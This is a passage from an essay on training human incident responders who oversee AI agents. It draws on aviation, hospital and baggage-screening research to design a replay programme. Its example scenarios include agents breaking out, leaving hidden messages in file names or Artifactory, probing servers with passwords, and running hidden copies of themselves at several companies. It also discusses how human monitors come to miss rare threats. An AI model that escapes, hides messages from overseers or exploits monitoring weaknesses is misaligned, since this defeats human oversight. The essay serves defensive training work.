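The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. An employer who sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June could report a large improvement even if its staff had learned nothing. An AI developer could get the same misleading result by giving its staff a hard replay before a course and an easy one afterwards.

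About three-quarters of users spent a minute or less on the lesson page, and a third closed it immediately. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later, but people who choose to finish a lesson may already be more careful. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because it only determined who was offered a lesson.

This is level 3 evidence, about behaviour at work, and it is unusually good because employees were busy with other things and did not know when a test was coming. It is not level 4 evidence, because the trial used fake emails and so did not measure whether the hospital suffered fewer real break-ins.

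Spotting phishing emails is only partly like responding to incidents. Both involve finding a rare threat among a lot of harmless activity, often while tired or distracted. But a nurse reading email has other work to do and may decide in a couple of seconds, while an on-call engineer has up to half an hour, can look things up and ask colleagues, and knows that judging the alert is the job. The training also differs, since a replay can take an afternoon and end in a discussion with an instructor, while most people close the phishing lesson's web page within a minute. The 1.7-point effect of phishing lessons is therefore a poor guide to the effect of replays.

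The trial gives good reason not to assume that training works just because it is compulsory and everyone completes it. UC San Diego Health's annual course was compulsory and completed by everyone, as are the Weather Service's simulations.

AI developers will struggle to run a trial like this on their own staff because they have too few responders. Suppose training raised the share of incidents that people judge correctly from 80% to 90%, a very large improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need about 200 independent decisions from trained staff and 200 from untrained staff. Detecting a 1.7-point drop from a failure rate of 10% would take around 4,500 decisions per group. A single developer might collect a few hundred decisions in replays over a year or two, but ideally it would never have enough serious incidents to collect that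 many from real ones. A fair test of whether training carries over to real incidents would therefore probably need several companies to pool their results.

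## What should a replay programme look like?

Research on pilots, hospital staff and baggage screeners can help with the design of a replay programme. Some of it concerns choices that take little effort to get right, such as whether trainees know what is coming.

### Surprise and variety

Airline pilots practise emergencies regularly, often in a standard form. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched their training. When the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. Geven thinks routine drills leave out the crucial step of recognising the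 emergency.

That study found a weakness in predictable drills, and a later experiment in the Netherlands tested a remedy. Twenty airline pilots spent about half an hour practising engine and rudder failures on a simulated light aircraft. Half knew which failure was coming and flew several identical repeats. The others knew only that something would go wrong, and the type of failure, its timing and the wind kept changing. All 20 then flew a circuit in which an engine lost power and the rudder later weakened. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the other ten.

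The unpredictable group had taken longer to identify the failures during practice, so a trainer who judged the two methods by practice scores would have picked the wrong one. The groups were small, though, and the pilots took the test straight after practising. The two groups also did about equally well with a faulty airspeed indicator, a problem unrelated to anything they had practised. Variety seems to have helped pilots use what they had learned in a new combination, but there is no sign that it prepared them for surprises in general.

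A trainer of AI responders shouldn't run three port sweeps in a row or start every replay at the alert. Some replays could begin an hour earlier, when nothing looks wrong, and a few sessions should come without notice.

### Realism

The paper casualty exercises that hospital staff held before the Manchester bombing suggest that people can make realistic decisions in unrealistic surroundings. Ratwatte and colleagues describe one exercise whose designers based the paper patients on a real emergency. Staff made almost the same surgical decisions as the original teams. This is encouraging for replay, although a decision that matches the original team's isn't necessarily right.

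Live drills use actors with fake wounds, but some actors also had to carry cards describing their injuries, because acting couldn't convey enough clinical detail. Live drills were better at including difficult people, such as casualties who ignored instructions or needed an interpreter. None of the six studies of paper exercises reported results on teamwork or command and coordination. A replay that one engineer works through alone probably wouldn't produce any either.

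Adaptive Capacity Labs recommends staged worlds that don't copy the trainee's own systems, an approach that dates from research on nuclear control room operators in the early 1980s. The approach is plausible for training judgement, but a responder with a 30-minute deadline also has to find things quickly, and one pair of forecasters in the radar experiments lost six minutes to unfamiliar software. An AI developer should therefore give trainees the dashboards and log tools they use at work, and put the rest of the effort into simulating calls from colleagues at bad moments.

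### Debriefing

A debrief is a structured discussion in which people go over what they did and decide what to change. The evidence for it is fairly strong. Across 46 samples, people and teams who debriefed did better than the comparison groups by 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. Researchers have described the 0.67 figure as a 25% improvement, meaning 25 percentile points. The average performer who debriefed did better than about 75% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect.

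The debriefs took only 18 minutes on average. Those with a facilitator had about three times the effect of those without, but only two samples had no facilitator. Video and similar aids made no clear difference, so a trainer can probably manage with the log and some notes. Many of the studies didn't assign people at random, and the effect was much smaller where researchers measured performance objectively (0.58) than where somebody rated it (1.07).

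These figures cover only debriefs meant for learning, in which participants did some of the analysis themselves. A manager who uses replay scores in performance reviews may get more guarded discussions and less benefit.

A replay programme should treat real incidents the same way. Ferree and colleagues report that several forecast offices used their simulator to review recent local storms. Forecasters could re-create what they had done and check whether the important data had been easy to see. An AI team that did this within a week of an incident would also record why its members acted as they did while they still remembered.

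### How often to practise

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combines results from 457 reports on how people lose skills they don't use. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13. If accuracy fell at a constant rate, someone who practised every three months would lose about a quarter of the accuracy gain between sessions, and someone who practised once a year would lose more than nine-tenths.

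Those figures are for skills with a physical component, and reading an agent's logs involves very little physical skill. Older research suggests that people lose mental skills faster than physical ones, so the intervals for responders may need to be shorter. Real pages also give responders practice, at least in the parts of the job that a false alarm requires.

Spreading the sessions out is better than holding them all in one training week. Donovan and Radosevich (1999) pooled 63 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Distribution of Practice Effect* and found that spaced practice beat massed practice by 0.46 standard deviations, though the size of the advantage depended on the task.

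*The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit* (2014) found that pilots kept their instrument scanning and aircraft control reasonably well, but that retaining the mental skills needed for manual flying may depend on how actively they supervise the automation. Similarly, an on-call engineer who always starts from an automated investigator's summary could lose the ability to investigate without one. Some replays should therefore withhold the summary, and others should include an incorrect one.

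### Why people miss rare threats

Even a well-trained responder may miss something that almost never happens. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises a 2005 study of simulated baggage screening by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people mainly become less willing to say that one is present. People don't seem to get worse at telling threats from harmless objects. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the average shift may be overestimated. Searchers also give up sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search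 for Threats* describes experiments in which they looked at fewer objects per image and declared images clear faster.

An on-call engineer whose last 50 pages were false alarms could easily drift the same way, and may start to accept a merely plausible innocent explanation as conclusive enough for OpenAI's rule. But reading a log for 20 minutes is quite different from glancing at an X-ray, and nobody seems to have measured how strong the effect is in incident response.

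### Hidden tests in live work

Airport security in many countries deals with the rarity of real threats by adding fake ones to screeners' normal work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called Threat Image Projection. The system inserts an image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and, when the screener reports it, immediately reveals that it was fake. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take more training. Detection rates reportedly rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that hadn't, but the performance data are classified, so outsiders can't check much of the evidence.

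Becker and colleagues tested the idea on students who searched for the letters T and O among similar shapes. Each letter appeared in about 10% of the ordinary images. The researchers then added 50 images that each contained a target, mostly the same letter. In an experiment with 81 students, detection in the ordinary images rose from 69% to 74%, with almost no false alarms. Detection of the letter they added often rose by eight points. The three-point gain for the other letter could be chance. In an earlier experiment, detection did not improve for a letter they never added.

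Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, had less success. They compared having two people check every image with having one person check it and spend the time saved on added images with known targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With discs that imitated tumours, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with targets from those without did not convincingly improve. Chen and Howe had hoped to justify a clinical trial but concluded that they couldn't recommend one. In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, the only one of seven remedies that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that this remedy also increased false alarms.

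More false alarms might be acceptable if staff have become too reluctant to stop agents. A worse problem is that staff may mistake a real alert for a drill, because drills can't make serious cases much more common without outnumbering the real ones. Suppose a team gets 200 pages a month and two of them are serious. If the company adds 20 archived incidents, serious-looking cases rise from 1% of pages to 10%, but 20 of the 22 are drills. A responder who finds clear evidence of a breakout at 3 a.m. would then have good reason to think it was probably a test. If the company adds only two, half of the serious-looking cases are real, but together the four make up only 2% of pages.

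Baggage screeners can accept those odds because they respond the same way whether a threat is real or fake, and they find out which it was within moments. A responder might spend half an hour on a fake incident, wake three colleagues and ring another company. Ratwatte and colleagues mention a related problem during a drill in a working hospital, where staff struggled to tell actors from real casualties, which put real patients at risk.

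If the company has people who review flagged trajectories in bulk, it would be safer to put hidden tests in their queue of less urgent cases than to send them by pager. This is much closer to baggage screening, because the reviewer records a verdict within a few minutes and the system then shows whether the case was a test. The company should tell reviewers that the queue includes hidden tests. It should also label every test permanently, or someone may later use one to tune a monitor as if it were a new case.

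Caruso and colleagues found that people were more reluctant to report targets when they got feedback after every image, probably because it kept confirming that nothing was there. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on the images they had added, and they recommend doing so. A reviewer should therefore be told at once about a missed test, but doesn't need confirmation after correctly judging each harmless case.

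### Preparing for the last incident

Replay may prepare people only for incidents like those that have already happened. Aviation has this problem even though airliners change slowly. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues argue in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (2022) that unexpected events have too many possible causes for pilots to train for each one, so pilots also need to solve problems flexibly. The problem is worse for AI developers, who replace their models within months.

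The experiments partly support this objection. Unpredictable practice didn't clearly help pilots with an unrelated failure, and students got no better at finding a letter that researchers never added. Chen and Howe cite earlier work in which frequently seeing one kind of tool helped people find a rarer tool, but frequently seeing water bottles didn't help them find a rare gun. Practice probably helps more when a new incident resembles the old ones in ways that matter to the responder.

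Some features of AI incidents should outlast any model. Logs arrive late, stolen credentials keep working until someone revokes them, and different teams hold different pieces of the evidence. Other features date quickly, such as the way an agent writes its reasoning or the monitor's usual mistakes. A trainer should choose cases for their lasting features and warn trainees about the dated ones. It is better to drop a case that depends entirely on one old model's habits.

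Altering a recording makes it less familiar. In the 27 June case, the trainer could have the agents leave messages in the names of test files instead of in Artifactory. In a second version, it could turn out that the security team had authorised the port scan, which would make the incident a null case with almost the same opening. But every log line, timestamp and staff message then has to fit the new story, and a single leftover reference to Artifactory could show that the recording was altered. The agents' later actions may also stop making sense, and the developer would then have to run the agents again.

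Near misses are more plentiful than serious incidents, and more of them will come from recent models. However, they don't show what would have happened next. If an agent tried a password and the server rejected it, nobody knows what the agent would have done with access. Trainers can still score whether the trainee noticed and understood the attempt, but they may disagree about whether it justified stopping the run, and they can't calculate a lead time because no harm followed.

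An invented scenario may be the only way to practise for something that hasn't happened yet, such as an agent running hidden copies of itself at several companies. Its records are tidier than real ones and there is no original team to compare with, but people can discuss it more frankly. USENIX's *Using Staged World Exercises to Practice Effective Incident Response and Analysis Techniques* (2026) describes a workshop where participants went through the chat transcripts, videos of responders and analysts' notes from a staged software incident, without legal or reputational worries. Few companies would share that much about a real failure.

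### A worked programme

The programme below is an example for a company with 12 people in its on-call rotation. The numbers are guesses informed by the evidence above, and no one has tested the combination.

**Cases.** The year's training uses 24 cases:

| Source | Serious | Null |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded, unchanged | 7 | 7 |
| Recorded, then altered | 3 | 3 |
| Invented | 2 | 2 |

The serious cases include near misses. Each source supplies equal numbers of serious and null cases, so suspecting that a case is invented doesn't help a trainee predict how it ends. Trainees know that some cases are null but not how many. Half the cases are serious, a far larger share than among real pages. This may make people too quick to stop agents, so the null cases count fully in the scoring. Members of a small team will remember their own incidents, so most recordings should come from other teams or, if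 lawyers allow it, other companies.

**Frequency.** Everyone attends one session a month in a group of three. A session lasts two and a half hours and covers two cases of up to 45 minutes, each followed by a 20-minute debrief. Two sessions a year start without notice, on a separate training pager, while a colleague covers the real one. The trainer ends the exercise immediately if a serious real alert comes in.

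**Roles.** Trainees take turns playing the engineer on call, someone from security, and the person responsible for the research run, who would like it to continue. A trainer plays everyone else and tells the trainees only what each person knew at the time. At least four of the serious cases continue after the pause, so that the group has to decide when it is safe to restart.

Before discussing each main decision, every trainee privately writes down a choice, a reason and the probability that something is seriously wrong. Someone who doesn't know the outcome scores these answers against criteria set in advance. The team sees its detection rate, the share of null cases it stopped and its decision times. Only the trainee and the trainer see individual scores.

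In the debrief, the trainees first reconstruct what they believed at each stage, then learn what happened and what the original team did. They finish by choosing one thing to change. If the fault lies in a tool or a rule, the trainer assigns the fix to a named person and checks at the next session whether it is done.

**Retirement.** All the groups work through a case within the same month, before details spread, and nobody is tested on it again. New staff can still practise on it, and engineers can use it to check that a new monitor catches old incidents. Every six months the trainer drops any case that depends on a tool the company has replaced or a behaviour its models no longer show.

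**Comparison group.** For the first six months, a random half of the team does replays. The other half spends the same hours, with the same trainer, reading and discussing written accounts of the same cases. All 12 people then work alone through eight new cases, four serious and four null, from recordings made after the programme began. The reading group then switches to replays. This design tests whether replaying an incident teaches more than reading about it, which the company needs to know because reading is much cheaper.

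The test produces 48 decisions from each half of the team. Even if all the decisions were independent, the company could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 80% to 97% correct. Detecting a rise from 80% to 90% would take 200 decisions per group, which would require about five companies of this size.

The sessions and the test would take about 550 hours of staff time in the first year. Preparing the 32 cases would add another 640 hours if each took 20 hours, for a total of about two-thirds of one person's working year. Because preparation would take more time than the sessions and the test, companies could save more time by sharing cases than by shortening their sessions.
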